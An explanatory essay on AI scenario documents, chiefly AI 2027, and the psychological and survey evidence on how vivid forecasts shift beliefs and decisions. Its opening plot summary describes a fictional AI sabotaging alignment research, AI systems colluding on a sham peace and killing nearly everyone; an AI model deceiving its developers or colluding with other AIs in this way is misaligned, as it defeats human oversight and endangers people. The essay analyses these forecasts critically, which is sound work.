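# How AI scenario writing is meant to change decisions, and the evidence that it does

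## What AI scenario documents are and how they are meant to work

*AI 2027* is a story, told almost month by month in places, about how artificial intelligence (AI) could overtake the best human researchers during 2027 and what might follow. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario document, which is a detailed, usually dated account of how events could unfold, published to inform or change decisions. People who write AI scenarios hope that governments, AI companies and the public will choose differently after seeing where events may be heading.

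The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that represents whichever developer is ahead. In 2025 its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, are clumsy and expensive. By early 2026 OpenBrain is using its own models in its research, and it makes progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without them. China, short of chips, combines its AI research into one state-led effort. In early 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. In the AI Futures Project's timetable for the story, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, arrives that December.

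The story's central decision comes between those dates. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs, but not proof, that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, which leads to a public outcry. A committee of ten company executives and officials must then decide whether to shelve the system while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

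In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on, according to a video of the scenario by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Later systems win the trust of the government and the military. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in mid-2030 the system that results from it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, two votes change and the committee decides six to four to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds successors whose reasoning humans can read. OpenBrain still reaches superintelligence, this time under the control of the same small committee. The leak and the outcry happen in both endings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the committee's own fears.

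### How the authors made it

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that five people worked on the scenario more or less full time for over half a year. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept writing what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over. When the story reached the wilder months of 2027, they stopped to run tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants make decisions in an unfolding imagined crisis. According to the scenario's home page, about 25 such exercises informed it. The team considered using one game as the plot but instead borrowed ideas from several. More than 100 people commented on a draft at the end of December 2024. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the text several times to make it engaging.

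Some parts of the story are much better supported than others. Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and they think it plausible that events could move up to about five times faster or slower than they describe. They say the politics is guesswork. In an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law, which did not happen. Kokotajlo told Sun that nobody should read much into the scenario's choice of winner for the 2028 presidential election.

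The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board when the scenario came out. Their medians (the dates by which they thought such AI was as likely as not to exist) were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) suggests thinking of the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning faster than roughly four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

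### The forerunner

Kokotajlo had tried the format before, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026. He began it at a workshop where people wrote short histories of the future against a timer. The post describes the method as writing a history of 2022, then writing 2023 as if that history were true, and so on. He chose this method because he thought most authors start from an ending and arrange the events to reach it, whereas reality runs forwards. At this stage he was writing for close colleagues. He hoped others would write such pieces too, because the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group he belonged to, wanted a collection for its strategy discussions.

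The piece became the main credential of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* credits it with foreseeing training runs that cost $100 million, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. Alexander adds that it got the date of the export controls wrong, since they came in late 2022 and not in mid-2024, and that a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda never happened. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) still called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo replied that he had been guessing at a plausible continuation of each year and had never been confident of every item. One success noticed afterwards is weak evidence for a method, though so few people wrote dated scenarios in 2021 that this one can hardly be a single lucky guess among many. A harder problem is that the piece covered years in which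 humans still did the AI research, while the most consequential part of *AI 2027* begins when they no longer do.

### Three kinds of document

Both of Kokotajlo's texts are forecast scenarios, which give their authors' best guess of what will happen. A recommendation scenario shows what its authors think should happen. *AI 2040*, from the same organisation, is a recommendation scenario that calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A set of alternative futures describes several courses of events, usually without favouring one, so that a planner can ask how a policy would fare in each. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote its AI scenarios as a set of this kind. Its process included a systematic first stage, drafting by its own staff, and structured feedback from a group of independent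 experts.

Each kind of scenario can fail in its own way. A forecast scenario fails if events take a different course for reasons its writers should have foreseen. A recommendation scenario fails if its plan wouldn't work or if nobody could carry it out. It doesn't fail just because the world ignores it, which its writers may expect. A set of alternative futures is poor if the actual future resembles none of them. In practice readers confuse these kinds, and *AI 2027* is easy to misread because its two endings make it look like a small set of alternatives, and the happier one is easy to mistake for advice. *AI 2027* includes this slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but does not endorse the committee rule with which that ending closes.

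### What the authors want from it

Kokotajlo and colleagues' main goal is to predict accurately, and they write that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They expect several benefits from the attempt.

One is that the writers notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Kokotajlo gave Sun an example from the exercises, in which some players had their advanced AIs design reliable lie detectors. Treaties then became easier to keep, since each side could question the other's leaders every day about cheating, but a president who used the same device to test loyalty set off a coup and a countercoup. An earlier, unpublished scenario led Kokotajlo to expect that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly become interested in safety rules. Writing in detail can also expose inconsistencies in the writers' own views. In Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025),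 *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, he says that several people who wrote out their expectations year by year found them inconsistent, and concluded that superintelligence would come sooner than they had thought. This evidence is anecdotal, and writing a vivid sequence of events may make it feel more likely to the writer, whether or not it is.

The authors also want public debate. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they offered $100 for each error a reader found, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. About 15 people sent in rival scenarios, but Kokotajlo judged most of them to be very low quality, so when he spoke to Sun the range of competing scenarios he had hoped for did not yet exist. The authors also like publishing dated claims because anyone can check years later who was right.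 Kokotajlo points out that people who never write down their expectations avoid that test.

The scenario is presented as a prediction, but it is also meant to influence people. The same introduction that disclaims exhortation states the hope of starting a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". Kokotajlo wrote in his launch note that he hopes the scenario will "help us all prepare", and he told 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation was to "wake up the world". Critics whom Sun cites go further and argue that forecasts of this sort always serve the aims of the people who frame them. Predicting and influencing are compatible up to a point, since an author can try to describe the likeliest course of events honestly and publish the result because that course looks bad. The two aims conflict if the publication works, because readers who respond by preventing the race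 ending also make the forecast wrong.

### From a document to a decision

A theory of change is a stated chain of causes from an activity to its intended result. For a scenario document, the chain has six steps. The document must reach a person, and it must change something that person believes. Others must then come to share the belief, because a minister or executive who holds it alone can do little, and one who does not know that others agree may stay silent. An option must be available, such as a bill, a treaty text or a security measure. Someone with the authority to take that option must take it, and the action must actually help.

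The following table uses only invented numbers to show how such a chain behaves. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The document reaches a person who matters | 80% | 80% |
| It changes that person's belief | 50% | 40% |
| The belief becomes shared | 50% | 20% |
| An option is available | 50% | 10% |
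| Someone with authority acts | 30% | 3% |
| The act helps | 60% | 1.8% |

No single step here is very unlikely, but the whole chain succeeds less than one time in fifty because the chances multiply. The table also shows which improvements would help most. Raising reach from 80% to 100% would lift the total only to 2.25%, while doubling the chance that someone acts would lift it to 3.6%. 80,000 Hours gives a rough figure of a million visitors to the *AI 2027* web page in its first weeks, but that is little evidence of the scenario's effect if a later step is unlikely to succeed.

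The odds for a single chain may understate a document's chance of having an effect, because a document can influence many people at once. Ten independent routes with a 1.8% chance each would give about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds. But real routes are far from independent. If nobody has drafted a workable treaty, for example, none of the readers who might have supported one can do so. A law that legislators would have passed without the scenario also adds nothing to its effect, however many of them had read it.

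A small chance can still justify the work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the act in the last step would lower by one percentage point the probability of a disaster that kills one million people. The expected benefit of the document is then 0.018 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 180 lives, for a few years of work by a handful of people, which few projects match. With human extinction at stake, the product becomes enormous, but careful readers should be uneasy about it because the same multiplication magnifies any error in the guesses.

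The calculation must also include the harm the document could do. A reader may conclude from *AI 2027* that superintelligence is close and that the country or company that builds it first will win everything, and so decide to hurry. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the document has this effect, and that hurrying raises the probability of the same disaster by two percentage points. The expected loss is then 100 lives, and the net benefit falls to 80. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 200 lives and the document does more harm than good. A difference of half a percentage point, in a quantity nobody knows how to measure, therefore determines whether the document is beneficial or harmful on balance. Harm may also take fewer steps than benefit, since a company or government can speed up alone, while slowing down usually requires a rival to agree.

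### Officials, companies and the public

Which step is likely to fail depends on the reader. Officials have the authority that the fifth step requires, and they are few enough for writers to approach directly. Congressional staffers commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, and some have taken part in the AI Futures Project's exercises. But an official also needs a legal power or a draft measure to use, and colleagues who will support it. An official who is persuaded of the danger but sees no way to restrain foreign rivals may well choose to try to outpace them.

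People at the frontier companies, also called labs, which develop the most capable AI systems, often hold the belief already. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect something like his scenario. He also said that the companies leave out security measures that would protect their models from theft, because those measures would slow them down against their competitors. If he is right, another vivid account of the danger will change little inside these firms, because they lack a way to be careful without falling behind. A scenario would have to influence them mainly through shared belief and an available option.

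Members of the public can vote, protest and make a subject hard for politicians to avoid, but they cannot sign a treaty or halt a training run. In the slowdown ending, their anger helps sway the committee. They also start with the least information. The AI Futures Project expects that as superintelligence approaches, people outside the companies will probably not know what the best systems can do, and Sun says that journalists like her depend on what knowledgeable people are willing to publish in readable form. A well-told story has the most room to change beliefs among these readers, though their beliefs also have the least direct effect on decisions.

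## How a detailed story changes what a reader believes

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how describing a possible event changes people's estimates of its probability. The early studies were mostly about elections, illnesses and accidents, and experiments on AI messages came much later. The older work isolates what a story adds to a bare claim such as "superintelligence may arrive within a few years". It is also relevant to a common complaint about *AI 2027*, because the features that make a future feel real to a reader can do so even when that future is unlikely.

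### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and then to predict the result. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. But the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's win-loss record, so the effect was inconsistent even within one experiment.

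Carroll explained the result by the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A rival explanation was that people are persuaded by the causal links they build when they explain an imagined event. To separate the two, Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. This suggests that a reader's change of mind may not be a sign that a scenario's reasoning is good. Much of *AI 2027* is about mechanisms, but a reader could become more convinced just by imagining the events it describes.

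Imagining something can also change what people do. For *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) sent experimenters door to door to talk about cable television, then a new service. The experimenters listed its benefits to some residents and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. Two to six weeks later, the researchers offered both groups a subscription. Of those who had imagined having cable, 47.4% subscribed, against 19.5% of those who had only been told the benefits. A free trial week attracted 65.8% of the imagining group and 41.5% of the other. The groups did not differ significantly in how many returned a postcard asking for further details.

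Residents who had imagined having cable were also no more likely than the others to think it would become popular. The researchers expected this, because these residents had pictured only their own use of it. Picturing something seems to change a person's beliefs about that particular thing, and *AI 2027* mostly has readers picture executives, officials and AI systems. A reader might finish it thinking that what a fictional committee does in 2027 is more likely to happen, but with much the same expectations for their own job or family.

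Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012), a chapter that reprints work from 1985, students who pictured an illness with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to picture an illness with obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to. Few people can picture a superintelligent machine on their own, so an abstract warning about one may leave them less worried than before. A scenario writer imagines the events for them, with named companies, meetings and months.

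Repetition may increase the plausibility of frightening material the most. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine 90 encounters in their own futures, each built from a random combination of a person, a place and an object that the student knew. The next day, the students imagined half of the events four times and the other half once. On a five-point plausibility scale, unpleasant events averaged 2.27 after one imagining that day and 2.77 after four. Pleasant events rose from 2.47 to 2.81, while ratings of neutral events barely changed. After one imagining, the students rated unpleasant events less plausible than neutral ones, but after four they no longer distinguished between them.

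Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in detail, ease of imagining and, above all, how stirring they found the events. These are correlations among 30 people who were imagining their private lives, so they don't measure what happens when someone reads *AI 2027*, then watches a video of it and hears its authors on a podcast. Still, plausibility ratings rose even though nothing happened between the first and fourth imaginings that could have made any of the events more probable.

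### Spelling out the parts

A second effect comes from how finely a description divides up an event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but most people judge the longer version more probable. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the support for its alternative, then:

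judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives "an AI catastrophe by 2035" a support of 2 and "no such catastrophe" a support of 8. The reader's judged probability of catastrophe is 2/(2+8), or 20%. A writer then describes several ways the catastrophe could happen, and its support rises to 4. The judged probability is now 4/(4+8), or 33%, although the reader has learned of no new event. If someone then described ways the catastrophe could fail to happen, and this doubled the support for "no such catastrophe" to 16, the judged probability would fall back to 20%.

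Doctors show the effect in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half received a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, now divided between the three added conditions and "none of the above", a total of 69%. They also gave gastroenteritis a lower chance, 16% rather than 31%.

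In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a patient with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had no reason to take the question as a hint that their own outcome was likely. Someone who reads a single detailed account of the next few years is in much the same position, because they see one future described and the others left unspecified.

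The effect also changed decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students in Toronto about a woman with fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When the researchers named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they added four more serious possibilities, 32% did.

But more detail does not always raise belief. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students how likely it was that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pet. Other students judged whether she hated "horses or some other types of pets", which describes the same possibility but adds an untypical example. Across a set of such questions, estimates averaged 56% for the plain description and 45% with an untypical example.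 A typical example, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference. If scenarios work in the same way, an episode that readers find far-fetched may lower their estimate of the general danger, even though the danger does not depend on that episode. The sham peace that two AI systems arrange in *AI 2027* might have this effect.

Giving a probability for each item in a list can also undo the list's effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 online participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then marked how likely the infection seemed on an unnumbered line, scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 among people who read about one species of flea and 61 among those who read a list of seven, as support theory predicts. But when each species came with its own small probability, adding up to the same 58%, the average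 dropped to 48. In a later experiment, the researchers described a medicine that caused headaches in 70% of users, and for some participants they added a further cause that affected 0.001%. Those participants rated a headache as less likely, even though the total risk was very slightly higher.

Karmarkar and Kupor think that people who see several small probabilities start to consider why the outcome might not happen, and combine those thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding. An honest scenario writer may therefore inflate readers' belief in the outcome by leaving probabilities out, or push it below what the figures imply by putting one on every branch.

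### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied how being absorbed in a story, which they call transportation, affects readers' beliefs. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a young girl in a shopping mall. Readers who reported more absorption agreed more with beliefs the story implies, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and marked fewer passages as seeming false. On this account, readers who are busy following the events and caring about the characters argue less with what they read.

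Green and Brock mostly measured absorption with a questionnaire and did not assign it at random, so cause and effect are hard to separate. People who already share a story's outlook may find it easier to get lost in it. Green and Brock also found that readers' beliefs moved by about the same amount whether the researchers labelled the text as fact or as fiction. This makes calling *AI 2027* "just science fiction" a weaker reason to expect that it won't influence readers. It also gives reason to doubt how much a note saying that the scenario is only one possibility can reduce that influence, because such a note is also a label.

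Stories have a modest effect on average. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled several dozen studies and reported correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it. The last column converts each correlation into a difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of individual answers.

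| Outcome | Studies | People | Correlation | Approximate effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

An effect of 0.35 SD means that the average person who encountered the story holds the belief more strongly than about 64% of people who did not, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The effect on behaviour is the largest, but that estimate comes from only five studies. Because the comparison is with people who encountered no story, it does not show that a story persuades better than a well-made argument on the same subject. An effect of this size is useful to a writer who hopes to influence a whole readership, but it is much too small to count as converting them.

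### Why more detail makes a story less likely

Detail can also mislead readers about how likely a story is. Two events together are never more probable than either one alone, and people who rate the combination as more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups gave low figures, but the average for both events together was more than three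 times the average for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people who had to think of their own apparently found a break harder to believe, even though an invasion was only one of the ways it could happen.

Adding events to a story and unpacking an outcome can both make a reader more confident, but they affect the true probability differently. Unpacking lists the different ways an outcome could happen. Any one of them would be enough, so a complete list leaves the outcome's probability unchanged. A story comes true only if all its events happen, so each added event makes the whole story less likely.

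Readers can easily underestimate how much each added event lowers a story's probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the exact story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% per step the chance is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. *AI 2027* contains far more than ten events, many of them dated to a specific month, so a reader who finds each one reasonable and concludes that the whole story is probable has made a large mistake.

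It would be just as wrong to conclude that the outcome is improbable, because many unlikely stories can lead to it. Suppose a disaster can happen by five independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of disaster is about 41%.

The routes to an AI disaster are rarely independent, though. Suppose all five require AI to speed up AI research dramatically. If that speed-up has a 50% chance of happening, and each route has a 20% chance once it does, each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of a disaster is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 34%. If the speed-up instead has a 20% chance, and each route a 50% chance once it happens, the total falls to 19%. If the five routes always occur together or not at all, the total is 10%, the same as for one route.

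Most disputes about whether *AI 2027* is plausible therefore depend on which of its events are necessary for the outcome. A misaligned superintelligence could still appear without China's theft of OpenBrain's model, the leak to the *New York Times* or the committee's exact vote. Multiplying the probabilities of such incidents gives a tiny number that is almost no help in estimating the danger. But the disaster at the end of the race branch is very unlikely if AI cannot take over most AI research, or if developers can reliably tell when a system has the wrong goals. Evidence for either condition would count against nearly every variant of the story.

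### The charge of false certainty

The pseudonymous critic titotal argued that *AI 2027* created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given errors in the model behind it. *Review: AI 2027*, published in *Inference Magazine*, gives examples of the uncertainty that the story hides. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated how long AI would take to overcome particular obstacles to outperforming the best programmers. His 80% confidence interval ran from two weeks to 18 months for one obstacle, and from one month to four years for making such a system cheap and fast enough. Scenario writers have to choose a date for the story, and a reader who sees only that date cannot tell how wide the interval behind it was.

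A detailed story can also leave out disagreements between experts. The scenario's method assumes that AI programmers better than any human would make AI research five times faster. The reviewer, who also expects rapid progress, thinks computing power for experiments is the limit and puts the speed-up between 20% and threefold. The story uses the fivefold figure, and nobody at OpenBrain finds the speed-up smaller than they had hoped. Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher quoted in the review, criticizes the scenario for burying critical assumptions and making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable.

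Jasmine Sun put the general objection to Kokotajlo in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, and he largely accepted it. He said that the scenario is one path through a tree of possible futures, that each added claim makes it less likely, and that the chance of events matching it exactly is "extremely small". He still expects the future to resemble it broadly. His remedy is to write more scenarios, since readers who see several should not mistake one for the future. His team was working on two more at the time of the interview.

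The reply is logically sound, because a low probability for the exact story is compatible with a high probability for something like it, as the five routes showed. It is weaker as an account of what readers do. Kokotajlo told Sun that most people seem not to mistake the best guess for a certainty. But the forecasters in Istanbul thought an invasion of Poland very unlikely, and mentioning it still raised their estimate of a diplomatic break. A reader can sincerely agree that *AI 2027* is only one possibility and still overestimate its probability.

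The proposed remedy, spelling out the alternatives, has better support. The Stanford doctors halved their estimate for gastroenteritis when other diagnoses were listed beside it, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend the practice to reduce overconfidence. They add that people should compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A paragraph saying that progress might stall doesn't meet that condition when the alternative is a story that a professional writer has reworked several times.

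The choice of alternative scenarios also matters. Both endings of *AI 2027* include superintelligence within a few years. Reading both may make a reader less sure whether the race or the slowdown will happen, but by the logic of support theory, two detailed versions of a world in which superintelligence arrives soon could make that shared premise seem more certain. Further branches that leave the main story later would have the same drawback. To correct an inflated belief in the premise, readers would need equally vivid accounts in which AI research hits an obstacle, or in which companies adopt AI slowly and unevenly. Kokotajlo told Sun that he would especially like optimists at the AI companies to write detailed scenarios of their own, but his contest brought in few good entries of any kind.

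The charge of false certainty therefore applies most to the scenario's dates and specific sequence of events, and less to its general warning. It is harder to say how far real readers have been misled, because the experiments on unpacking and conjunctions used questions of a few sentences, while a long document can include footnotes and stated doubts and gives readers time to reconsider.

### From belief to action

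People can believe in a danger without knowing what to do about it. Health campaign researchers have long studied fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to get people to protect themselves. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), divides the response into two judgements. People first judge how severe the threat is and how exposed they are to it. If either seems low, they give the message no further attention. If they feel threatened, they then consider efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that they can take it.

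The second judgement determines how people respond to the fear. People who judge their efficacy to be high try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who judge it to be low try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying that the threat is real or turning against whoever raised it. On this model, a more frightening message that offers no usable action can make people less likely to act than a mild one would.

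The evidence supports the importance of efficacy more clearly than it supports the warning about backfiring. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 independent samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 SD. Messages with a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43 SD, compared with 0.21 SD for messages without one. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found larger effects when the message asked for a single act than when it asked for a repeated one.

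A stricter analysis, *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), is less encouraging. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did rather than what they said they intended. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Both findings can be right, because a frightening message may shift attitudes a little on its own without changing behaviour. Six experiments are also weak evidence for a general rule.

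*AI 2027* does well on threat, the first half of Witte's model. The danger in its race ending could hardly be more severe, and its dates are near enough for readers to see that they themselves are exposed. It offers much less on efficacy, the second half. Kokotajlo told Sun that his recommendations would be in a separate document, which was still in preparation. He described it as a "policy playbook" with a scenario to show how its proposals would work out. Huang's complaint that *AI 2027* buries the points at which people could intervene is also about efficacy. The reviewer for *Inference Magazine* took AI progress seriously and praised the scenario for conveying how fast it could be. Yet he found it difficult to say what a responsible leader of a government or an AI company should do, and he saw sensible objections to every proposal he considered, including a pause and global governance.

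The residents in the cable television experiment had no such difficulty, because they only had to accept the subscription the researchers offered. Most health campaigns are similar, because the recommended act protects the person who takes it. But executives and officials get little protection from slowing down alone. For them, efficacy depends largely on what they expect others to do, and even a vivid story doesn't change that expectation if it persuades each of them separately.

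## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Researchers have begun to test messages about AI directly, though mostly with material much shorter than a scenario document, such as a few headlines, a paragraph about job losses, a brief argument or an hour-long public event. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or watch a video of it. The existing studies are easy to misread because researchers measure several different reactions and often call them all "concern".

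Four of these reactions should be kept separate. Perceived probability is how likely a person thinks an event is. Worry is how much it troubles them. Policy support is whether they favour a particular measure, such as a limit on automation. Voting priority is whether the issue matters enough to them, compared with issues like prices or healthcare, to affect their vote. People can have one reaction without the others. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life.

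### Estimates of the danger

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the likelihood again.

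In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%.

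That means roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would appear in about one poll in fifteen. AI Impacts also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the weakest at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Readers may therefore find an argument compelling without changing their minds about the danger.

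The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. One commenter on the results suggested that participants had moved towards the experts' number. If so, a writer who quotes a 5% risk to show that the danger is serious may reassure readers who had assumed it was higher.

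AI Impacts calls the work casual and did not check it carefully for errors. It compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the polls may explain part of the reversal. People also changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider than when they typed a number or clicked a range, which suggests that some of the changes were noise.

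Estimates rose more at a live event where the speaker could answer objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

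These 89 people estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

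Participants' confidence in their estimates also increased, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among those with little prior knowledge. After about an hour with one speaker, these newcomers were more pessimistic and more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that beliefs really changed, but it also fits the complaint that vivid warnings make people too certain.

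The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or of wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual in that its median estimate before the talk was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results.

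Some scenarios might also make good outcomes seem more likely. In a pilot experiment, 42 members of an online chat group estimated the chances that the United States and China would cooperate on AI during the next 100 years. About half first read a scenario in which they were the American president, a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and every adviser recommended a military strike. This group gave a 48% chance to an agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, while the group that read nothing gave it 39%. For a robust pause in AI development by both countries, the figures were 19% and 13%.

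A combined test of the pilot's four questions gave a result that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The experiment had so few people, and no comparison text about China or AI, that it cannot show that the crisis itself made the difference. Expecting cooperation is also different from choosing it, since 38% of those who read the scenario (about eight people) authorised the strike.

### Worry about AI

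Researchers can find much larger effects when they ask about worry, partly because of how they ask. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a report of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control of AI. 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Those who read the story reported the largest average increase, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 to 1.52 for the other texts.

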